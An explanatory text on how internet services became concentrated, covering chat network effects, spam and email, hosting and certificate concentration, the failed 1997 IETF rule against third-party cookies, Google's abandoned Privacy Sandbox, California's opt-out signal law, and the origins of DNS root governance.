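One reason is network effects, which occur when each user of a service benefits from the others being on it. Suppose that two chat services can't exchange messages. A woman has 50 friends, of whom 40 use only the larger service and 10 use only the smaller. Reaching each friend is worth $1 a month to her, and the smaller service's better software is worth another $15 a month. The larger service is therefore worth $40 a month to her and the smaller one $25, despite its better software.

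The larger service is worth $40 to her and the smaller one $25, so she stays with the larger. If all her friends moved with her, the smaller service would be worth $65, but none of them has a reason to go first. She would switch on her own only if at least 18 of the 50 friends were already on it. Newcomers with similar friends make the same choice, so the gap between the services tends to widen. Woods reports that Clark calls such markets "tippy".

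If the two services exchanged messages, she could reach all 50 friends from either, and the better software would win. The effect is also weaker if people use both services, as many do with chat apps.

Network effects of this kind don't explain concentration in web hosting, because a visitor can reach a website no matter which company hosts it. Economies of scale matter more there. A content delivery network keeps copies of its customers' web pages and videos on servers in many cities, so that the data has less distance to travel. Ma and colleagues built a model of why companies pay for this. In the model, a company's profit from its traffic is

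α(v − p)e^(−βq)

where v is its revenue per unit of traffic, p is the price it pays for delivery, q is the delay, α is the traffic it would have with no delay, and β is how sensitive that traffic is to delay. They compare a video service (α = 10, β = 1) with a search service (α = 6, β = 0.1). One unit of delay cuts the video service's traffic from 10 to about 3.7, but the search service's only from 6 to about 5.4. The video company will therefore pay much more for fast delivery, especially if each unit of traffic earns it a lot. The model helps to explain why content delivery networks appeared and why firms such as Google and Microsoft built their own networks out towards their users.

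The model explains the demand for fast delivery, but the small number of suppliers has more to do with costs. Servers in a hundred cities cost far less per customer for a company with a million customers than for one with ten. Ma and colleagues note that local internet providers often let delivery networks install servers in their buildings for free, because a nearby copy of a popular film saves them from fetching it repeatedly over a long-distance link. Providers have less reason to make the same offer to a small host whose content few of their customers want. A large network can also absorb a flood of malicious traffic that would knock a small one offline.

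### How email stayed open and chat did not

Anyone can still set up a mail server and exchange messages with any other server, using protocols that no company owns. But most people use a large provider, and spam is one of the main reasons.

Early users mostly expected each other not to flood shared channels with messages that few people wanted. Coyne describes how they enforced this norm with software fixes, pranks, verbal abuse and death threats. Some thought system administrators should decide punishments. Members of LambdaMOO, an online community, drew up petitions and voted on them.

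In 1994 two lawyers, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, advertised their services for a US green card lottery on more than 5,500 boards of Usenet, a system of public discussion groups. They then published a book on how to get rich the same way, in which they argued that the community's codes of behaviour had no legal force and that entrepreneurs had no duty to respect them. Canter and Siegel correctly saw that these codes relied on people caring what other users thought of them.

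Spammers took advantage of both missing functions. Sending a million emails cost almost nothing, and the sender could forge the return address. In 2004 Microsoft's Bill Gates proposed charging postage on email, but by then most people regarded free access as essential to the internet.

Legislators had more success at first. Thirty-six US states had passed laws against spam by 2003. Of these laws, 22 required a label such as "ADV" in the subject line and 26 let recipients sue, while California and Delaware banned unsolicited commercial email outright. Congress then overrode most of these state laws with the CAN-SPAM Act, which let companies send advertising until the recipient opted out. It gave individuals no right to sue and the Federal Trade Commission no extra money for enforcement. One technology company found that 97% of spam in 2004 broke the new law's rules.

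Coyne blames this outcome on a belief that the internet could not be governed and on lobbying by advertisers who wanted a single weak rule. The Act was weak, but it is unclear whether a strong one would have worked. Coyne accepts that spam was hard to trace and that no state had a complete solution, and the internet provider AOL received more spam from abroad after the law passed.

Email providers came to rely on filters to stop spam, and filters work better for large providers. A provider with hundreds of millions of mailboxes sees a new kind of spam early and learns from every user who reports it. Filtering also depends on a sender's record, so legitimate messages from a new mail server may end up in the spam folder. Coyne says about 160 billion spam emails are sent a day, nearly half of all email, which is a heavy load for anyone running a server alone.

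Large providers can also set rules for everybody else. In 2024 Google began requiring anyone who sends thousands of messages a day to Gmail users to prove that the messages come from the domain they claim. The methods of proof are published standards that a few companies enforce, and they finally give email a partial way to verify a sender's identity.

Chat began with a similar open design. Volunteers developed a protocol in the late 1990s that the IETF standardised in 2004 as XMPP. Like email, it lets a user on one company's server talk to a user on another's. Google built its Google Talk service on XMPP in 2005 and soon connected it to outside servers. From 2010, Facebook let people use XMPP software to reach its chat service, but it never opened the service to other companies' servers. In 2013 Google introduced Hangouts, a replacement for Talk that could not exchange messages with outside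 servers. Facebook later withdrew its XMPP access.

XMPP survived, and anyone can still run a server for it. The example of the two chat services suggests why the platforms could leave. Suppose the services had been connected, and a user had 40 friends on the larger one and 10 on the smaller. If the larger service cut the link, the user would lose contact with 10 friends if they were on the larger service, and with 40 if they were on the smaller. Even the largest email provider has had little reason to cut its link to other providers, because its customers could no longer reach their banks, employers and anyone else who used another provider.

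### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the companies' percentage market shares. Three companies with shares of 50, 30 and 20% give 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800, and a monopoly gives 10,000. US competition authorities consider a market competitive if it scores below 1,000 and highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

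Squaring the shares gives most weight to the largest companies, so the index can show large differences that simpler measures hide. In both Azerbaijan and Hong Kong, for example, five companies host 59% of the most popular websites. But the top two host 42% and 5% in Azerbaijan, compared with 33% and 12% in Hong Kong, which adds 1,789 points to Azerbaijan's index and 1,233 to Hong Kong's.

The example comes from *Formalizing Dependence of Web Infrastructure* (Habib, Ruth and colleagues, 2025), which compared 150 countries. It defines concentration as the "work" needed to turn the actual distribution of websites into one where every site has its own provider. On a scale from 0 to 1, this equals the HHI minus 1/C, where C is the number of websites. Ten websites split 5, 3 and 2 among three companies would score 0.38 − 0.10 = 0.28. With 10,000 websites, 1/C is only 0.0001, so multiplying the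 paper's scores by 10,000 gives almost exactly the HHI on its usual scale of 0 to 10,000.

In May 2023, the researchers recorded which companies provided three services to the 10,000 sites that Chrome users visited most in each country. The first was hosting, which here means delivering the page to the visitor, even if another company stores the original. The second was providing the site's entry in the domain name system (DNS). The third was issuing the certificate that a browser uses to check that an encryption key belongs to the site.

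| Service | Average HHI | Most concentrated | Least concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | 1,429 | Thailand (3,548) | Iran (411) |
| DNS | 1,379 | Indonesia (3,757) | Czechia (391) |
| Certificates | 2,007 | Slovakia (3,304) | Taiwan (1,308) |

Cloudflare was the largest host in every country except Japan, where Amazon was. In Thailand, Cloudflare delivered 60% of the popular sites. The more a country's sites relied on these two companies, the higher its score tended to be (a correlation of 0.90), whereas reliance on other global companies such as Google and Microsoft made little difference. The number of hosts also made little difference. Thailand and Iran were at opposite ends of the ranking even though they had similar numbers of hosts (328 and 444).

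DNS is concentrated in much the same way as hosting because many sites buy both from the same company, and Cloudflare usually requires its hosting customers to use its DNS. Certificates are the most concentrated of the three. Only 45 organisations issued them for all the sites in the study, and seven of these accounted for 98% of sites. Certificates are also the main way websites prove their identity, and browser makers decide whose certificates to accept. The major browsers never accepted the state issuer that Russia set up in 2022.

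A low score doesn't mean a country is independent. Turkmenistan had the second-lowest hosting score, but Russian companies hosted a third of its popular sites and local companies only 4%. The index's thresholds should also be applied with care, because competition authorities use them to judge mergers within a market, and a country's popular websites are not a market in that sense.

When Habib and colleagues measured hosting again in May 2025, the scores had changed little overall, though Cloudflare's share had risen by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Brazil's score changed most, rising from 1,446 to 2,354. Cloudflare's share there grew from 36% to 46%, which accounts for 820 points of the 908-point increase.

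The results differ somewhat when researchers count all registered domains instead of popular sites. *Hosting Industry Centralization and Consolidation* (Zembruzki, Sommese and colleagues, 2021) found that five American companies hosted more than a third of some 150 million domains, but that local companies hosted most national domains, such as those under Germany's .de. Counts of all domains can mislead, however. About 17 million domains moved to Google's cloud between 2020 and 2021 because one hosting company changed its policy, and all of them led to the same placeholder page. Habib and colleagues avoid most of this problem by including only sites that people visit, but they count a site with a million visitors the same as one with a thousand.

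### Outages and the benefits of scale

Three failures in the autumn of 2025 showed the effects of this dependence. On 20 October a fault in Amazon's system for managing its own DNS records disrupted thousands of sites and apps. On 29 October a bad configuration change disrupted Microsoft's cloud. On 18 November Cloudflare went down worldwide. *Cloudflare and sovereignty*, a 2025 post by the owner of a small site that went down with it, attributes the outage to an internal configuration error. The post adds that a site's owner can store its data anywhere and still depend on the company that inspects and delivers its traffic.

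The outages don't show that large companies are less reliable than small ones, but sharing a host does make websites fail together. Suppose 100 websites each use a different host, and each host fails one day a year. If the sites all moved to one host that failed just as often, each would still be down one day a year, but all on the same day. Someone whose bank, employer and usual source of news were among the 100 would lose access to all three sites at once. A large host would have to fail much less often than a small one to make up for these simultaneous failures, and some probably do.

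Scale has other benefits. When a big provider improves its security, all its customers get the improvement at once, including those who would never have made it themselves. Cloudflare spread QUIC to so many websites in the same way. Zembruzki and colleagues found that the five largest hosts accounted for 64–71% of the domains that supported the newer IPv6 addresses, much more than their share of all domains. Having fewer companies issue certificates may also be safer, since many small issuers struggle to meet the security requirements and an attacker needs to break into only one issuer that browsers trust.

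### What standards bodies and courts can do

*Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (RFC 9518), by the engineer Mark Nottingham, argues that standards bodies have only a limited ability to prevent concentration but can still help to reduce it. The paper was published in the IETF's own series, but it gives one engineer's view and is not an internet standard. The Internet Society's *What Can Internet Standards Do About Centralization?* notes that Nottingham's paper went through more than two years of review and discussion, and that it treats centralisation as sometimes beneficial.

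*What Can Internet Standards Do About Centralisation?* (Nottingham, 2023) makes the modest claim that a working group can write a standard for something that only proprietary services offer, or design a protocol that lets people change provider without losing their data or contacts. The history of email and chat supports this claim. But the paper also compares standards bodies to regulators, and the IETF lacks a regulator's main power, which is to make companies comply. For example, it couldn't stop Google from abandoning XMPP, a standard it had published.

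Governments can impose such a duty. Since March 2024, the European Union's Digital Markets Act has required Meta to let rival services exchange messages with WhatsApp and Messenger if they ask and meet the security conditions. This connection would let the woman with 50 friends choose the better software. But it helps only if rivals ask, and the first two that Meta connected to WhatsApp, in November 2025, were small newcomers called BirdyChat and Haiket.

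In August 2024 a US federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying to be the default on phones and browsers. A year later he barred exclusive deals of this kind and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, but he refused to make it sell Chrome. In April 2025 another judge found that Google had also illegally monopolised parts of the market for online advertising technology. The government lost its case against Meta that November, when a third judge decided that TikTok and YouTube now compete with Facebook and Instagram for users' time.

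None of these cases concerned hosting, DNS or certificates. US law allows a company to become dominant by being cheaper or better, and only forbids gaining or keeping a monopoly by unfair means. A host that grew because it delivers pages faster and blocks attacks more cheaply has done nothing illegal, even if many websites go down when it fails.

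## How a privacy rule for cookies lost to advertising

Because the web lacked a payment system, sites that couldn't easily charge readers sold advertising instead, and advertisers pay more when they know something about the person who will see an ad. Advertisers came to rely on the cookie, a small piece of data that a website stores in a visitor's browser. In February 1996 a few engineers in the IETF noticed that cookies would let a company follow people from site to site, and they wrote a rule to prevent it. DoubleClick, which became one of the largest advertising networks, had incorporated only a month earlier. This is probably the closest recorded case of a technical community setting a norm just before powerful interests arrived, but the browser makers ignored the rule.

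### How a cookie follows someone between sites

A browser fetches a page by sending a request to a server, which sends back a response. HTTP, the web's main protocol, handles each request separately, so a shop's server can't tell from HTTP alone that the person now paying is the one who put a book in the basket a minute ago. Lou Montulli, a programmer at Netscape, solved this problem in 1994 with the cookie. The server includes a line such as "Set-Cookie: id=8841" in its response, and the browser stores the value and returns it with each later request to the same server.

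However, a single page often comes from several servers. A news page may contain the address of an image on an advertising company's server, and the browser fetches that image automatically. The advertising company can then set its own cookie, called a third-party cookie because it comes from a site other than the one the user chose to visit. The browser's request for the image normally also identifies the page that the image is for.

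Suppose a woman reads an article on news.example on Monday and looks at running shoes on shop.example on Tuesday. Both sites show banners from ads.example.

| Day | Request goes to | Page named in the request | Cookie sent | Cookie received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | news.example | none | none | none |
| Monday | ads.example | news.example/politics | none | id=8841 |
| Tuesday | shop.example | none | none | none |
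| Tuesday | ads.example | shop.example/running-shoes | id=8841 | none |

After Tuesday's banner loads, ads.example has a record that browser 8841 read about politics and then looked at running shoes, even though the two sites have exchanged nothing. If ads.example supplies banners to 1,000 sites, it can add visits to all of them to the same record. The record doesn't include the woman's name, but if the shop passes her name on when she pays, the whole record can be linked to her. Without the cookie, ads.example would have to rely on her IP address, which may change from day to day or be shared by a whole household.

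### A default of "off"

In December 1995 the IETF's working group on HTTP asked a sub-group to agree on a standard way for servers to remember visitors. David Kristol, an engineer at Bell Labs, led the sub-group, and Montulli was one of its eight members. They started from Netscape's cookies because millions of browsers already used them, and set out to make Montulli's specification more precise.

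Koen Holtman, a Dutch participant, had worked out on his own that third-party cookies could be used to build profiles. He persuaded the others that Europeans, at least, would object. The European Union had adopted a directive in October 1995 that called for informed consent before companies collected personal data. The engineers found the threat by studying the protocol, before they knew of anyone exploiting it. They were only dimly aware of advertising networks, and DoubleClick didn't come up in their discussions until June 1996.

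The rule appeared in February 1997 in RFC 2109, *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Kristol and Montulli, 1997), which called a request "unverifiable" if the user could not review the address before the browser used it. Requests for embedded images are usually unverifiable. For such a request, the browser could use cookies only if the image's server fell within the domain of a cookie from the page the user had chosen. Browser makers could offer a setting that lifted the restriction, but it had to be off by default. Under this rule, the woman's browser would have refused the cookie on Monday, and ads.example would have had no identifier to connect her two visits.

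The IESG, which had the final say on standards, wanted even stricter privacy language. The draft was nearly finished in July 1996 but took another seven months to appear, because of the IESG's exchanges with the sub-group and ordinary delays. One participant complained in August that the default would hurt web commerce. Harald Alvestrand, a member of the IESG, replied that he couldn't see how losing the ability to track users would harm advertisers much, and the matter seemed settled.

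The rule's publication drew press coverage and angered advertisers. In March 1997 Dwight Merriman of DoubleClick argued that turning third-party cookies off by default amounted to banning them, because 99% of people would never change the setting. Participants sent 69 messages on the subject in a week. Supporters answered that ad networks could still choose and deliver ads, and that the rule would hurt only business models built on tracking.

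The advertising networks also felt that the IETF had ambushed them, and they had a point. Anyone could join the mailing list, but that openness was no use to the networks because they didn't know that engineers there were writing a rule that affected them, and nobody told them.

Dan Jaye proposed a compromise called certified cookies. Independent auditors would vouch for how a company used its cookies, and a browser would accept cookies only for purposes its user had approved. By August 1997 the group was repeating the same arguments. Kristol took the privacy rule out of the draft so that the group could agree on the rest, then put it back in February 1998, and to his surprise nobody objected. The IESG held the document for two more years while its members prepared separate guidelines on the use of cookies. The new standard, RFC 2965, came out in October 2000 with the privacy rule essentially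 intact, and the major browser makers largely ignored it. In 2011 the IETF replaced it with a standard that described how browsers actually handled cookies and let browser makers decide how to treat third-party cookies.

### Whether an earlier rule would have worked

Kristol later concluded that timing matters. When his group first met, Netscape dominated the browser market and advertising networks barely existed. By the time the rule appeared 14 months later, Microsoft's Internet Explorer had perhaps a quarter of the market, and the networks had built their businesses on third-party cookies. Online shops had also written software around Netscape's version of cookies.

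The delay also caused a technical problem. The new standard added extra fields to each cookie, and the two leading browsers read them differently. Navigator took the first field it didn't recognise as the cookie's name and value, while Internet Explorer took the last, so the engineers had to move the new cookies into a separate line of the response. Websites would have had to send both kinds until enough browsers understood the new one, and browser makers had little reason to support it until websites sent it.

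This explains the failure of the new format better than the failure of the privacy default. A browser maker could have turned off third-party cookies by default without adopting the rest of the standard. Netscape added a setting that let users turn them off, apparently in response to the IETF's discussions, but left them on by default.

Kristol's evidence about money explains that choice. Netscape and Microsoft were giving browsers away to win market share while selling software for web servers. Their paying customers wanted advertising, and many advertisers wanted targeting. Users, who paid nothing, rarely complained. According to one industry count from 2001, they rejected fewer than 1% of cookies, though many didn't know what a cookie was. Netscape ignored a rule that its own employee, Montulli, had helped to write. A critic at a large vendor, possibly Netscape, told Kristol that the vendor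 would never support the standard.

Publishing the rule in July 1996 would therefore probably have changed little, because the browser makers would have had the same paying customers. The best opportunity came before September 1994, when Netscape released its first browser with cookies. Turning cookies off by default would have cost nobody any revenue then, and advertising networks would have had to plan around it. But Netscape alone made that decision, while trying to please a customer who needed a way to remember visitors, and the IETF hadn't yet begun to discuss cookies. The browser makers' interests explain the rule's defeat better than its timing does, although each year of delay gave them more customers who would object.

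### The business built on tracking

During the dispute, reporters asked Kristol whether he knew of any actual violation of privacy, and he had to say no. That changed in January 2000, when news spread that DoubleClick, which had merged with Abacus Direct, planned to combine its browsing records with Abacus's database of named shoppers. Federal regulators began an investigation, and DoubleClick shelved the plan. Google bought DoubleClick in 2008.

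Shoshana Zuboff, a professor at Harvard Business School, gave the best-known account of this kind of business in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). A search engine needs some of the data people leave behind when they use it, such as which links they click, to improve its results. Zuboff calls the rest "behavioural surplus". In her account, in about 2001, under pressure from investors after the dot-com crash, Google's managers discovered that they could use this surplus to predict which ads a person would click. Advertisers paid for these predictions, and other companies copied the method. Competition for better predictions then led companies to collect more kinds of data, and eventually to influence what people did, because companies can most easily predict behaviour they have caused.

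The history of cookies supports the first part of this account but suggests an earlier start, since DoubleClick was building profiles about five years before the turning point Zuboff describes. The last part is more doubtful. Cory Doctorow, in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), objects that Zuboff believes too much of what advertising companies tell their customers. He thinks targeting mostly finds people who were already inclined to buy, and that the largest companies owe their power to monopoly rather than to a new ability to control minds. Doctorow's argument therefore supports breaking up the companies, while Zuboff's supports banning the practice no matter who carries it out.

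Estimates of what tracking is worth also vary widely. In 2019 Google turned off third-party cookies for a random sample of users and found that large publishers earned 52% less, on average, from showing them ads. The same year, the economists Veronica Marotta, Vibhanshu Abhishek and Alessandro Acquisti studied one large media company and found that cookies raised its revenue by only about 4%. Google's comparison is more reliable because it used a random sample, but it probably overstates how much publishers would lose under a general ban. Advertisers in the experiment could move their money to the many users who still had cookies, while under a ban they could only move it to other media or accept less precise targeting.

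Advertising also pays for search, email, maps, video and news for billions of people, including many who couldn't afford subscriptions. Yaron Goland of Microsoft argued in the 1997 debate that small sites depended on advertising and that the web would be less diverse without them. A small site can't employ its own sales staff, so it needs an ad network to fill its ad space. Cookies also help advertisers avoid showing one person the same ad 50 times and find out whether an ad led to a sale. Much of this would survive without tracking across sites, since an ad for running shoes can appear beside an article about marathons. The 1997 rule would have cost sites the extra revenue from targeting, which may have been large for some and small for others.

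### Signals that websites could ignore

After the browser makers rejected the default, privacy advocates tried to let users state their wishes to websites directly. In May 1997 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops many of the web's standards, started the Platform for Privacy Preferences, or P3P. Each site would describe its privacy practices in a standard vocabulary, and the browser would compare that description with the user's preferences.

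Microsoft built part of P3P into Internet Explorer 6 in 2001. By default, the browser blocked third-party cookies that lacked an acceptable P3P description, but it couldn't check whether a description was true. In 2010 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found errors in the descriptions from about a third of the 33,000 sites they examined. Google sent a sentence saying it had no P3P policy, and Internet Explorer accepted its cookies because the browser ignored words it didn't recognise. P3P made extra work for honest sites and seldom led to penalties for careless or dishonest ones.

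Do Not Track, which browser makers began to add in 2011, was much simpler. The browser added a line to every request it sent, asking the recipient not to track the user. In 2012 the main advertising groups in the United States offered to respect the signal if users had chosen it themselves. Microsoft then announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send it by default, and the groups refused to honour it, arguing that it no longer expressed a choice. If Merriman was right that almost nobody changes a default, few people would send a signal that advertisers had agreed to respect.

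The W3C's working group closed in 2019 without winning broad support for the signal. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Stronger Privacy for Californians* attributes the failure to a lack of regulation rather than to the technology, because websites did not have to comply. In *Background and Development of Global Privacy Control*, a talk to California's privacy regulator, Zimmeck (2026) pointed out that Chrome still had the setting in July 2026.

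### Blocking by default in Safari and Firefox

A browser can block cookies without the advertiser's cooperation. Apple's Safari has restricted third-party cookies by default since its release in 2003, with a rule close to the IETF's. Google found a way around that restriction, and in 2012 it paid $22.5 million to settle Federal Trade Commission charges that it had misled Safari users about tracking. Mozilla's Firefox began blocking cookies from known trackers by default in 2019, and Safari has blocked nearly all third-party cookies since 2020.

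These decisions help separate the two explanations for the defeat of 1997. Apple and Mozilla acted long after advertising networks had become established, so a late start didn't make the rule impossible to apply. Neither had many advertising customers to offend, because Apple makes most of its money from devices and Mozilla belongs to a non-profit foundation. Both receive large payments from Google for making it their default search engine, but search ads depend mainly on what the user has just typed and don't need third-party cookies. Money doesn't explain everything, though, because Mozilla's income came from much the same source in 2013 as in 2019, yet in 2013 it planned to block third-party cookies and held back after advertisers objected.

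Firefox has since moved to a subtler method called partitioning, which Mozilla introduced in 2021 and later turned on for everyone. The browser keeps a separate set of third-party cookies for each site the user visits. On news.example, the woman's browser would store id=8841 from ads.example. On shop.example, it wouldn't send that cookie, so ads.example would give it a new number, such as id=2093. The advertising company could still count her visits to each site but couldn't use the cookies to join the two records. Embedded tools such as video players and chat windows keep working because they usually need to remember a visitor only within one site.

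To measure the difference, Grib, Verna and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Google’s Privacy Sandbox*, used an automated browser to visit the 10,000 most popular websites and accept cookies wherever it could. In Chrome, third parties set ordinary, unpartitioned cookies on about 70% of the sites where it succeeded. In Firefox, the figure was about 2.5%, and most of the cases they checked were false alarms, such as zoom.us receiving a cookie from zoom.com.

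Neither browser has ended tracking. Companies can also recognise a browser by its combination of screen size, fonts and other settings, a method called fingerprinting, or ask people to sign in. Around two-thirds of web use takes place in Chrome, which is owned by Google, a company that earns most of its revenue from advertising.

### Chrome's abandoned phase-out

Google nevertheless planned to remove third-party cookies from Chrome, originally by 2022. In 2019 it launched the Privacy Sandbox to develop replacements. It then postponed the removal several times. Winaero's *Google turns off key Privacy Sandbox technologies* (2025) attributes the delays to resistance from advertisers and slow uptake of the replacements.

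The replacements moved ad targeting into the browser. With a tool called Topics, Chrome would infer a few broad interests, such as sport, from the woman's recent browsing and share some of them with advertisers, occasionally adding a random one. Advertisers wouldn't learn which sites she had visited. With another tool, Protected Audience, the shoe shop could add her browser to a group of people interested in running shoes. When she later opened a news page, Chrome would run an auction on her computer between the advertisers whose groups she was in. Researchers showed that both tools could leak enough information to identify some users.

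Google's competitors had a more serious objection than the ones advertisers had raised in 1997. Google could still learn about people who signed in to its search engine, YouTube or Gmail, while smaller advertising companies would lose their main source of data. Google would also design and run the system that those competitors would have to use instead. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation in 2021, and the next year Google made binding commitments not to favour its own advertising business. Because of the delay, a privacy measure that two competing browser makers could have adopted in 1997 with little risk to competition now threatened to strengthen a dominant company.

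Google gave up the phase-out in July 2024 and proposed a new prompt that would let users choose. In April 2025 it dropped the prompt too. The law firm Hunton reports that Google cited "divergent perspectives" among publishers, regulators and advertisers. The CMA's *Investigation into Google's 'Privacy Sandbox' browser changes* records that in June 2025 the CMA proposed to release Google from its commitments, since Google had abandoned the plan that prompted them, and that it did so on 17 October 2025. AdExchanger's *Google pulls the plug on Topics, PAAPI and other major Privacy Sandbox* reports that Google retired most of the Sandbox the same day.

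Chavez (2025), in *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*, gave low adoption as one reason for the retirement. Grib and colleagues repeated their visits every week from June 2025 to January 2026 and found similarly low use. Of 265 organisations that had enrolled to use the restricted tools, only 50 used any Sandbox tool in the first week and 41 in the last. Protected Audience fell from about 8% of sites to almost none by early August, well before Google's announcement. Partitioned cookies, which Chrome offers as an option, were the exception and appeared on about half of sites. Even so, Google's own advertising domain set partitioned cookies on only about 12% of sites and ordinary ones on about 55%.

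Grib and colleagues conclude that even a company as large as Google couldn't force the change through technology alone, and they suspect that only regulation could. Their measurements don't fully support this, because the data collection began almost a year after Google had abandoned the phase-out. Earlier studies they cite, from when companies still expected to lose third-party cookies, found Topics on 30–40% of sites and Protected Audience on up to 25%. Although the studies used different methods, they suggest that many companies had begun to prepare and stopped once the threat had gone. Similarly, in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, their notice on Topics, Chrome's engineers expected its use to fall from 13% of page loads because advertisers could keep using third-party cookies. Google probably had the power to force the change, but its own interests and the competition authorities gave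 it reasons not to.

### California's opt-out law

California has revived the idea of a signal, this time backed by law. The state Assembly passed the final version of AB 566 by 57 votes to 3, and the bill became law on 8 October 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB566*, 2025). *California's Opt Me Out Act* (Mahoney, 2026) calls it the first US law to require browsers to offer an opt-out signal. Every browser, on computers and phones, must have the setting by 1 January 2027.

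The leading signal is Global Privacy Control, defined in W3C's draft standard *Global Privacy Control (GPC)* (2025). It works almost exactly like Do Not Track. The browser adds a line with the value 1 to each request, and scripts on the page can read the same setting. But California's privacy law already requires businesses to treat the signal as a valid request not to sell or share the user's personal information. California fined the cosmetics chain Sephora $1.2 million in 2022 and Disney $2.75 million in February 2026 in cases that involved ignoring the signal, according to The Record's *Big Tech fails to opt out users requesting not to be tracked*.

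The signal has got much further than its predecessors because it has legal force. W3C's *WG New Spec* (2026) reports that more than 385,000 websites declared support by August 2026 and that at least five states required businesses to honour it. Amazon received about 349.5 million requests to opt out of this kind of advertising in 2025, mostly from visits with the signal already on. One person may visit many times, so the figure doesn't show how many people opted out.

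Compliance is harder to judge. The privacy firm webXray visited more than 7,000 popular sites from a California address with the signal on. It found that Google kept tracking in 86% of cases, Meta in 69% and Microsoft in 50%, according to The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at ‘industrial scale,’ survey finds* (2026). Google replied that the audit misunderstood its products, and Microsoft said that some of its cookies serve operational purposes. The companies' defence has some force, because the law restricts selling and sharing data, not setting cookies, and an outsider who sees a cookie can't see what happens to the data afterwards. But the same difficulty makes violations hard to detect. Europe has had trouble too, despite requiring consent for most cookies. On sites where Grib and colleagues' browser managed to refuse consent, third parties still set long-lasting cookies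 more than 40% of the time.

AB 566 requires browsers to offer the setting but not to turn it on, so it leaves open what the default should be, the question that defeated RFC 2109. Czarnecki (2026) raised it in *Intent to Prototype*, a proposal to build the signal into Chromium, the code that Chrome and many other browsers share. He noted that the privacy-focused browsers Brave and Cromite send the signal by default, and asked whether anyone had discussed Chromium's default, given the effect on advertising. Another developer, Mike West, had already suggested leaving the settings and their wording to each browser maker, but he hadn't addressed the default. If Merriman's estimate of how few people change a default is roughly right, the choice of default will matter more than how easy the setting is to find. The law's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 566*, protects browser makers from liability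 when a site ignores the signal.

The law's effect outside California is also uncertain. The Markup's *Why a new California law could change the way all Americans browse* (2025) suggested that it would help people nationwide. That would happen if companies found it easier to build one browser for everyone. But *Chrome's GPC privacy toggle will seemingly only show up where required* (Cubbins, 2026) reports that Google will probably show the setting only where local law requires it.

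The California Privacy Protection Agency is meanwhile trying to close gaps in what websites must do. Its *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026) would require a business to apply the signal to any profile it links to the browser, even one without a name, and to show visitors that it has done so. In one example, a customer sends the signal while signed in on one device and later signs in on another without it. The business would not be allowed to treat the missing signal as permission to sell her data.

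The agency, also called CalPrivacy, opened formal consultation on the rules on 4 December 2026. The rules would recognise Global Privacy Control by name. They would also require businesses to honour a signal before loading tracking technology used to sell or share data (CalPrivacy, 2026). The public can comment until 20 January 2027, so browsers will have to offer the setting before the agency finishes revising the rules for the websites that receive it.

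## Who governs internet names, numbers and standards

Even a network with no central control needs a few shared lists, and somebody has to keep them. Browser makers could ignore the IETF's cookie rule because their browsers worked just as well without it, but they couldn't have made up their own internet addresses, since a packet arrives only if routers agree on where its address leads. For about 25 years, the lists were kept mostly by one engineer, Jon Postel. Since 1998, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit company in California, has kept them. Governments have argued ever since about whether a private body should have the job, and "multistakeholder" became the official name for the arrangement during that argument.

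### Why an open network needs single lists

The lists cover addresses, names and protocol numbers. If two companies used the same public IP address, packets would reach one or the other depending on where the sender was. If two banks held example.com, a customer couldn't know which would receive her password. Protocol numbers, such as those that mark a packet as TCP or SCTP, work only if everyone uses the same ones.

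The ARPANET's engineers numbered hosts in the order they were installed, so UCLA was 1 and Utah was 4. *The problem of future users* recounts that many of them came to dislike exposing these accidents of history to users. A single table of names, which the information centre took over in the 1970s, worked while the network was small. But in 1982 David Clark advised designers to plan for up to 25,000 hosts, too many for every site to keep in a table.

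Paul Mockapetris's domain name system (DNS), published in 1983, divides the list of names into a tree. Whoever runs a branch has authority over every name in it, except in the parts they delegate to someone else. Stanford can therefore name its own machines without asking the operator of .edu, and nobody has to maintain the whole list.

Postel wanted each domain to have a "responsible person" who could deal with any host that caused problems. Many organisations named a vice-president, who then forgot about the role or let his password expire. By 1986 Elizabeth Feinler, who ran the information centre, was calling the scheme an administrative nightmare, and the engineers gave most of the work to the people who looked after the machines.

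### What the root does when a browser looks up an address

When someone types www.example.org into a browser, their computer sends the name to a resolver, a server that looks up names for many people. Their internet provider or a company such as Google probably runs the resolver. If it has no stored answers, it sends the same query to three servers in turn.

| Server | What it returns |
|---|---|
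| A root server | Names and addresses of the servers for .org |
| A server for .org | Names and addresses of the servers for example.org |
| A server for example.org | The IP address of www.example.org |

The browser then contacts the website directly. The resolver stores each answer for a set time, which is two days for the root's answer about .org. During those two days, it can look up any other name ending in .org without querying the root again.

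The root servers all hold copies of one small file, which lists about 1,400 top-level domains, such as .org, .com and .fr, and the servers responsible for each. If someone deleted .fr from that file, resolvers would lose track of it as their stored answers expired. Within about two days most people couldn't reach .fr sites by name, although the sites would still be running. In February 2022 Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's domains. ICANN refused, saying its mission didn't include punishing anyone.

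Whoever controls the root zone file also decides which new top-level domains exist and who may sell names in them. The company Verisign runs .com, which had more than 150 million names in 2024. At that year's wholesale price of $10.26 a name, those names bring in over $1.5 billion a year.

This power depends on other people's consent. Resolver operators choose which root servers to use, and the protocol doesn't stop them from switching to servers with a rival root file. But an operator who switched alone would risk sending customers to different sites from the ones everyone else reaches with the same names. That risk discourages operators from leaving the single root, much as people are discouraged from leaving the largest chat service because their contacts use it.

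### Postel's redirection of January 1998

Postel had assigned the network's numbers since the early 1970s. By the 1990s he did this at the University of Southern California under a US government contract, and his operation was known as the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). He tried to keep politics out of the work. For national domains, for example, he used an existing ISO list of two-letter country codes so that he wouldn't have to decide what counted as a country.

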